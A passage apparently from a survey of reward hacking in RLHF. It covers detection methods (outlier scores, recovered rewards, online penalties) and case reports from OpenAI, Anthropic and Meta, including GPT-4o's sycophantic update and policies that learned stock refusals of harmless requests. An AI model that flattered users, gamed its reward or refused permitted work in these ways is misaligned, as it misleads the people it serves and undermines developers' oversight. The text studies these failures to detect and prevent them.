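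If the starting policy's responses follow a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, the chance that a response lies at a Mahalanobis distance of at least D from their mean is e^(−D²/2). That is 88% for a distance of 0.5 and about 4 in a million for a distance of 5. Miao and colleagues flag a response when this chance is below 1%, and call the share of flagged responses the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP). It should start near 1% and rise as unusual responses become more common.

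In experiments with the same four language models and 15 datasets, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. GPT-4 independently flagged hacked responses, using guidelines that covered excessive caution, irrelevant answers, and verbose or repetitive text. The flagged responses were consistently far from the starting policy's responses. Straight-line distance did not separate them clearly, and outliers in a standard reward model's representation were not reliable signs of reward hacking. Developers therefore have to train an InfoRM model to use MOP, but they can use it to monitor a policy that learns from another reward model.

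MOP measures how unusual a response is, so it can miss an exploit that was already common in the starting policy's responses. It may also flag a real improvement that the starting policy would rarely have produced. The 1% threshold depends on the Gaussian assumption. Miao and colleagues drop unusual responses before fitting the distribution so that the assumption holds better, but this could understate how much responses vary and increase false alarms.

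To reduce reward hacking, the method lowers the reward by a multiple of the distance. On helpfulness prompts, this penalty won 51 to 62% of comparisons against a KL penalty applied to the same reward model and lost 13 to 17%. Its advantage was smaller on harmlessness prompts, where it won 30 to 33% and lost 24 to 28%. Without either penalty, the InfoRM reward model showed no late decline on helpfulness prompts but some on harmlessness prompts, and the distance penalty suppressed that decline. GPT-4 made these judgements too.

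Miao and colleagues also cite low MOP as evidence that the distance penalty works. But a policy trained to keep the distance small will have a low MOP even if it has found exploits that the distance does not measure. Once a signal becomes part of the reward, the developer needs a different signal to check the result, and the win rates are better evidence here. Miao and colleagues also recommend MOP for choosing training settings and deciding when to stop, and report tests that support both uses.

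### Testing what the reward depends on

Perturbation tests change the policy's responses in ways that should not affect quality, then score them again. Suppose 60% of a counselling policy's replies begin with "Okay", and deleting the word lowers the reward for those replies by 0.2 points on average. The opening then accounts for 0.12 points of the policy's average reward. If this contribution keeps growing, the policy is getting more of its reward from the habit.

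Such a test covers only the features someone thinks to change, and a careless edit can also alter quality. The reWordBench results described earlier come from altering fixed responses, so they do not show whether tracking a reward model's sensitivity would catch reward hacking during training.

Another approach recovers the learned reward from the policy's behaviour. In the earlier derivation, optimisation multiplied a response's probability by exp(score/β). Taking logarithms reverses this:

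recovered reward = β × log(new probability / old probability) + a constant for the prompt.

The more a response's probability has grown, the higher its recovered reward.

Beigi and colleagues estimate this reward without access to the original reward model or the probabilities. They train a network to pick out the trained policy's response when it is mixed with four from the starting policy, and use the network's scores as the recovered reward. They then use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the network's internal activity into a small number of active features, to see which features contributed to each score. Finally, they look for features that contribute unusually strongly to the scores of known hacked responses.

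In tests with five known reward models, the rank correlation between recovered and actual rewards was 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives it as at least 0.89 in every test. The suspicious features identified hacked responses with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, much better than the raw reward score did. For over-cautious policies, these features included stock refusals, hedging and safety phrases.

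Beigi and colleagues also tried to reduce reward hacking by training the policy further with a penalty on the suspicious features. In a simulated setting, this raised the gold reward from 3.52 to 4.38, while a KL penalty reached 3.78 and InfoRM reached 3.95. In another setting, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while appropriate refusals rose slightly.

This method audits a policy after training, and Beigi and colleagues call online detection an open challenge. It also needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the kind of reward hacking it is meant to find, so it is poorly suited to unexpected exploits. Wang and colleagues distinguish such audits from monitoring during training and from safeguards applied when the finished model responds to users.

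### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues use a language model to look for exploits as the policy trains, and change the reward in response. Their method, Dynalize, produced the list of counsellor behaviours used in the retraining test described earlier. Every five steps, the language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 responses from the previous step, two for each of 16 prompts, along with their reward scores and labels showing which responses scored above average for their prompt.

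GLM 5.2 looks for faults among the high-scoring responses and can add one penalty to a list of penalties if it finds the same fault under at least two prompts. A smaller language model checks every new response against the list. Each fault subtracts 0.5 from the reward, and under the Bradley-Terry formula a difference of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% preference for the higher-scoring response. A penalty is removed when no sampled response triggers it. Writing the penalties doesn't interrupt training, but checking every response takes extra compute.

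A sample of 32 responses reveals common habits quickly but can miss rare ones. If a fault occurs at random in 20% of responses, it has a 99% chance of appearing under at least two of the 16 prompts. The chance falls to 47% for a fault in 5% of responses and 4% for a fault in 1%. In a run of 200 steps, a fault that stayed at 1% would take about 125 steps on average to appear under at least two prompts in the same sample. The language model would still have to recognise it as a fault.

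Dynalize acts only after a habit has begun to spread. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew just as it had without penalties, until a penalty explicitly covering this opening took effect. By the end of training, replies averaged more than four of the listed faults without penalties and fewer than two with Dynalize. The penalties suppressed what they targeted, but judging whether they improved quality requires the outside benchmarks.

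| Policy | Clinical counselling (1 to 6) | Creative writing (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 58.9 |
| Unpenalised, average over steps 150–200 | 3.39 | 56.0 |
| Dynalize, best checkpoint | 3.92 | 62.1 |
| Dynalize, average over steps 150–200 | 3.84 | 60.8 |

GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also judged both benchmarks, so its own preferences could have inflated the gains. Two other judges scored the counselling conversations and found late differences of 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 for GLM 5.2. This makes the counselling result more credible, but no other judge scored the creative writing.

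About half the counselling gain comes from one of the benchmark's five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid formulaic phrasing. Its score rose from 2.52 to 3.66, a large but unsurprising gain, since the penalties target unnatural and formulaic writing. The other four criteria, which include clinical accuracy and ethical conduct, improved by 0.19 to 0.35 points.

The penalties also replace some of the psychologists' judgement with a language model's. For example, one penalty discourages offering a patient two options, and another discourages explaining why a technique works. If psychologists preferred such replies for good reasons, Dynalize would train the policy to avoid useful behaviour. A developer could have experts review new penalties, which would take far less time than relabelling the responses.

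Penalties were still needed when the reward model received more of the conversation. In another experiment, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model's input showed when earlier replies had used the same opening. Benchmark scores still rose and then fell without penalties, but stayed high with Dynalize.

Some signs of reward hacking appeared in the policy's reasoning, which the reward model did not score. In the unpenalised creative-writing run, the share of reasoning traces that named r/WritingPrompts, the online forum that supplied the prompts, rose from 1% to 59%, an increase that a monitor checking only the finished stories would miss.

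### Comparison with stopping early

Much of Dynalize's late advantage comes from the decline of the unpenalised policy, which a developer could have avoided by stopping training sooner. In counselling, stopping at the best checkpoint would have raised the unpenalised policy's score from 3.39 to 3.69, closing about two-thirds of its 0.45-point gap with Dynalize. In creative writing, it would have closed 2.9 points of a 4.8-point gap, or three-fifths. Based on the two other judges' scores for the counselling conversations, early stopping would have closed 57% and 78% of the gap.

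These figures overstate the benefit of early stopping, because the same benchmark was used to choose the checkpoint and to measure its quality. Benchmark scores contain random error, so the highest of several scores is usually too high. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best score will exceed the true quality by about 0.08 on average, which is about a quarter of the 0.30 points credited to early stopping.

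Like Aouad and colleagues' experiment, the calculation assumes that the developer can recognise the peak. Running the benchmark throughout training makes this possible but costs more. To limit the cost, Baldo and colleagues replaced the benchmark's usual patient simulator and judge with GLM 5.2.

Comparing one method's best checkpoint with the other's late average also treats the methods unequally. If the developer may choose the best checkpoint from each run, Dynalize leads by 0.23 points in counselling and 3.2 in creative writing. Early stopping then recovers 57% of the improvement over the unpenalised policy's late average in counselling and 48% in creative writing. Both peak scores may be somewhat too high, but this bias now applies to both methods.

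A cleaner test would choose the checkpoints using one set of simulated patients and writing prompts, then compare them on another. It would also repeat each run with several random seeds, because a lead of 0.23 between two runs could be partly luck. If the lead persists, the penalties do more than prevent a late decline, since early stopping can at best recover the best policy the run produced.

### Human labels and simulated ones

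Most of these signals have some support from reward models trained on human labels, but other models usually judge whether quality improved.

| Signal | Source of preference labels | Measure of quality |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Simulated (Gao and colleagues); human (Miao and colleagues) | Gold model; GPT-4 |
| Split-data reward models | Human (Bai and colleagues) | Second reward model |
| Ensembles | Simulated (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*); human (Eisenstein and colleagues) | Gold model; larger reward model and PaLM 2 |
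| Outliers in the representation | Human (Miao and colleagues) | GPT-4 |
| Recovered reward | Known reward models stand in for the truth (Beigi and colleagues) | Known reward models and GPT-4 |
| Online penalties | Human (Baldo and colleagues) | Language-model judges |

The source of labels can affect a study's conclusion. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human labels, judged ensembles less favourably than the earlier study, which used simulated labels. The choice of judge also matters, because if the judge rates an exploit highly, a monitor that misses it will appear to have made no mistake.

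Eisenstein, Miao, Beigi, Baldo and their colleagues mainly tested changes to the reward, and did not test whether having people label the flagged responses would improve the preference data. Even an unreliable detector could make this labelling much more efficient. With the detector described at the start of this section, and 1% of responses hacked, labellers would review about 10 flagged responses per exploit found, compared with about 100 if the responses were chosen at random.

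## What developers report from real labelling and deployment

In most of the experiments so far, another model judged whether quality had improved. Companies that build chat assistants can ask people to judge quality instead, using paid labellers throughout a project and users after release. Their reports describe faults that a simulation would miss, such as labellers rewarding answers with broken links. But most of these reports lack a control group, and outsiders can rarely check them because the companies publish only part of their data and methods.

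### Human ratings under heavy optimisation

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reported that human ratings fell as policies were optimised further against a reward model, two years before Gao and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a gold model. OpenAI's researchers trained a reward model on about 47,000 human comparisons, then used it to train several policies to summarise Reddit posts, with a different KL penalty for each. Labellers compared the policies' summaries with those written by the original posters.

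Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under stronger optimisation, people rated the summaries lower than the reward model predicted, and eventually they tended to prefer the ones the model scored lower.

One policy, about 250 nats from its starting point, wrote formulaic summaries that still gave the rough gist of each post. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended in swearing. Other summaries also called a landlord, a roommate and an employee stubborn. The team's final policies stayed much closer to their starting points, at 14 and 18 nats.

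Before training the final reward model, the team collected about 12,000 comparisons involving policies trained against the earlier one, an early form of iterated RLHF. The published curve of human ratings against KL divergence uses only the earlier reward model, so it doesn't show whether the new labels delayed the decline in ratings.

### How OpenAI checked its labellers

An earlier project had produced summaries that labellers rated highly but researchers thought were fairly poor. The OpenAI team therefore gave new labellers paid training, in which they sometimes saw which summary the researchers preferred and why. Only labellers who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough went on to the main task. In that task, they wrote down what they understood from each summary, then read the original post and chose between the summaries.

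On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). On part of the training data, taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still collected only one label for most comparisons so that it could label more of them.

Filtering the labels generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still worth including, and excluding the labellers who agreed least with others did not help. Zhang and colleagues' gains from filtering may therefore not carry over to data from trained and closely supervised labellers.

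The team also looked for "labeler drift", a gradual change in labellers' standards. Most batches included comparisons between summaries from the same fine-tuned model and human-written ones. If labellers began to prefer one source more often, their standards had probably changed, since the sources had not. The preference stayed roughly constant. This check takes little effort and is easy to copy, but it can't reveal errors that labellers made from the start, or errors that affect only the new kinds of summary that a trained policy writes.

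Labellers may also find a model's output harder to judge after RLHF. Two labellers agreed on 71% of comparisons between summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter model before RLHF, but on 60% afterwards. If every disagreement came from independent mistakes, the labellers' error rate would have risen from 18% to 27%. The 60% figure has a standard error of 6 percentage points, so the fall could be partly due to chance.

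### Weekly labelling at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes collecting preference data on a regular schedule. Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and chose the better of two replies at each turn. For about five weeks, the researchers updated the models roughly once a week. Crowdworkers made 22,000 helpfulness comparisons with these updated models, in addition to 96,000 with earlier ones.

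The researchers had found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, and believed the data contained too few high-scoring responses. A policy trained to earn high scores would supply more of them. Because RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, the researchers offered crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, describes the procedure as effective but expensive and time-consuming.

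Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from repeated collection to the earlier ones, but the newer policies also had about 20% more preference data, different reinforcement learning settings and a reward model that could read twice as much text. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment on two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. The first policy's reward model learned only from replies by the earliest model. The second's learned from equal parts of replies by the earliest model, replies chosen by best-of-N and replies by the updated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

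This is good evidence from human labellers that the source of the responses matters as well as the number of labels. It does not isolate the effect of repeated collection, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-N sampling, which needs only one earlier reward model. The prompts also differed, because each policy trained partly on the prompts from its own comparisons. The researchers also think their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, which would have made the later labels more accurate. Wolf and colleagues' simulations avoided the last two problems by keeping the instructions and the gold model fixed.

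Collecting preference data repeatedly did not make the reward model's scores trustworthy. Human ratings of the final policies rose during training, but by much less than the reward model predicted. Much of the gap came from the training prompts, which were conversations that other models had helped to write. The reward model scored a single reply at the end of each one, whereas crowdworkers talked to the policy itself over several turns. When the researchers used the reward model to score those real conversations, its predictions were considerably closer to the human ratings but still too high. A developer who tracks reward only on stored prompts can therefore miss problems that arise once the policy has influenced the conversation.

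Ranking responses also became harder as they improved. The final reward model ranked 74% of held-out pairs correctly when the responses came from the earliest model, 70% when they came from best-of-N sampling and 67% when they came from the updated policies.

### What Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded

Bai and colleagues supervised their crowdworkers less closely than OpenAI had. They selected workers for how well they wrote and did not filter them by label quality. Researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons.

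Crowdworkers were told in their instructions that lying isn't helpful, but they often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work, a fault they could have found by clicking.

A different fault came from the labelling question. To explore how the models could fail, the researchers asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies and pick the *more* harmful of two. The data therefore contained many bad replies but few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request, and a flat refusal was enough for a high harmlessness score. Early policies overused stock responses, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed even slight displeasure.

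In this case, the preference data covered high-quality replies poorly, which led to reward hacking. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training the policy on a larger share of ordinary requests for help, which changed the prompts but not the labels. For future work, they proposed asking crowdworkers to choose the best reply to a harmful request, so that the data would include examples of good replies.

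### Five versions of Llama 2

Meta collected preference data repeatedly on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports more than 1.4 million comparisons, which labellers made in weekly batches while Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of its chat model. Labellers wrote a prompt, chose between replies from two versions of the model and recorded how strongly they preferred one. Before each new round of tuning, Meta collected comparisons of the latest model's replies to keep the reward model accurate as the replies changed.

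The chat model improved from version to version, but more than the labels changed:

- The reward models had more data each time, and Meta also collected more prompts for training the policy.
- Up to the fourth version, Meta fine-tuned the model on the best of several sampled replies. After that, it added PPO.
- The third version became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhymes. Meta then began to include the best replies from all earlier versions in the training data, and reports that this helped considerably.
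- After the third version, Meta introduced a separate method to make the model follow instructions throughout a long conversation.

Meta did not train a comparison model on the same number of labels from a single round, so the size of the benefit from fresh responses is unknown.

Meta checked for reward hacking by comparing its reward model's scores with those of a second reward model trained on public preference datasets. It saw no divergence and suggested that repeated updates might be helping to prevent it. The evidence that the updates helped is weak. Meta's own reward models had also learned from public datasets, so they could share errors with the second model. The KL penalty and early stopping could also explain why the scores did not diverge.

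The finished model's win rate against ChatGPT varied with the judge. GPT-4 gave the latest version a win rate of more than 60%, lower than the rate from Meta's own reward models. On a separate set of helpfulness prompts, human evaluators preferred the largest Llama 2 model to ChatGPT in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% ties, so it won about 53% of the comparisons that had a winner. Because the prompts differed, these results only suggest that GPT-4 favoured the model more than people did.

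*Llama 2* also argues that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model leads directly to a better chat model. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found this link to be weak. Meta's labels did not provide a test of the link, because reward model accuracy, training method and prompts all changed together.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up signal

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night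 and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says more simply that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

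Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but testing changes separately can miss a problem that only their combination causes. Suppose, hypothetically, that the original reward deducts 0.25 points for flattery, and each of three changes reduces the deduction by 0.1. Flattery still loses 0.15 points after any one change, but gains 0.05 after all three. If flattery began in 10% of replies and β is 0.05, the earlier formula for a biased reward puts it in under 1% of replies after any single change and in 23% after all three.

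OpenAI then tested the combined model before release. The offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small group of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable results and released the update.

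The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies, and usage. Training had directly rewarded the ratings, so a policy that had learned to win approval through flattery would probably do well. The testers' impressions were not part of the training signal, so they were more informative than their small number suggested.

In its two posts, OpenAI promised changes to the data and the release process. It would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even when the A/B results looked good. The company also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to announce even subtle updates. Neither post reports whether these changes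 worked.

### What outsiders can verify

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an outside news report, records complaints from users who saw the sycophantic replies. This gives evidence of the fault and its timing beyond OpenAI's own account.

OpenAI's explanation is hard to check from outside because the company did not publish the weight of the thumbs-up signal, the test results or the rewards that individual replies received. OpenAI calls the explanation an early assessment and says that the changes "may have played a part". To establish the cause, it would need to retrain the update several times, leaving out one change each time, and measure sycophancy in every version. If most of the sycophancy disappeared only when the thumbs-up signal was left out, user feedback would be the main cause. If most of it disappeared whichever change was left out, the cause would be the combination of changes.

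Earlier experiments by Sharma and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues make OpenAI's account plausible, but they don't show how much the real thumbs-up signal contributed in April 2025.

### A verbal habit that spread after release

Monitoring can be slow to find a less obvious fault, as a later OpenAI case shows. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes models that increasingly mentioned goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. As with the opening "Okay" in the counselling experiment, only the repetition was a fault.

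After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overly familiar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed the model mentioning creatures such as goblins asked for these to be included in the check. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch. The increase did not seem alarming, and OpenAI began tracing the cause only when GPT-5.4 showed a larger increase some months later.

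ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of its replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per reply as the rest. OpenAI then compared training responses to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI does not say whether human preferences shaped this signal, so the case is better evidence about monitoring rewards than about labellers.

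Rewarding the habit in one setting also spread it to others. During training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. Some of the model's responses then became fine-tuning examples, which could reinforce the habit. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered out training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company had to suppress the habit with an instruction.

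This account gives more evidence for the cause it proposes than the posts on sycophancy do, because it compares scores and tracks the habit during training, but it doesn't include a model retrained without the suspect reward. The instruction was public before OpenAI explained it. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that it appeared in code the company had published for Codex, its coding agent. This confirms that OpenAI was suppressing the habit, but doesn't show where the habit came from.

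A company with hundreds of millions of users can measure very precisely how often a word appears once it knows which word to count, but in this case people had to notice the pattern first. The reward audit also depended on knowing the word, so it would not have found an unknown habit without a wider search.

### When approval and benefit separate

Repeatedly collecting preference data keeps it close to what the policy writes, but it cannot help when people approve of a reply that does not serve them. People disliked OpenAI's overoptimised summaries, so labels on them could correct the reward model, whereas users in the GPT-4o trial liked the update, so more ratings of the same kind would have reinforced the mistake.

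The broken links show that some of this gap comes from how people judge replies. Crowdworkers would probably have rejected the replies with broken links if they had had the time and instructions to open each link. Flattery is harder to correct this way, because a user may enjoy a reply and understand it fully but regret acting on it a month later.

OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction addresses that delay. A developer could test it by asking the same users to rate a reply immediately and again some weeks later. If approval rose for candid replies and fell for flattering ones, the later ratings would make a better training signal. They would still be biased, because users who had been harmed might have stopped using the product, while those who had become dependent on it might still rate it highly. For advice with a checkable result, such as whether a repair worked or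 a diagnosis was correct, the developer could also record the result.
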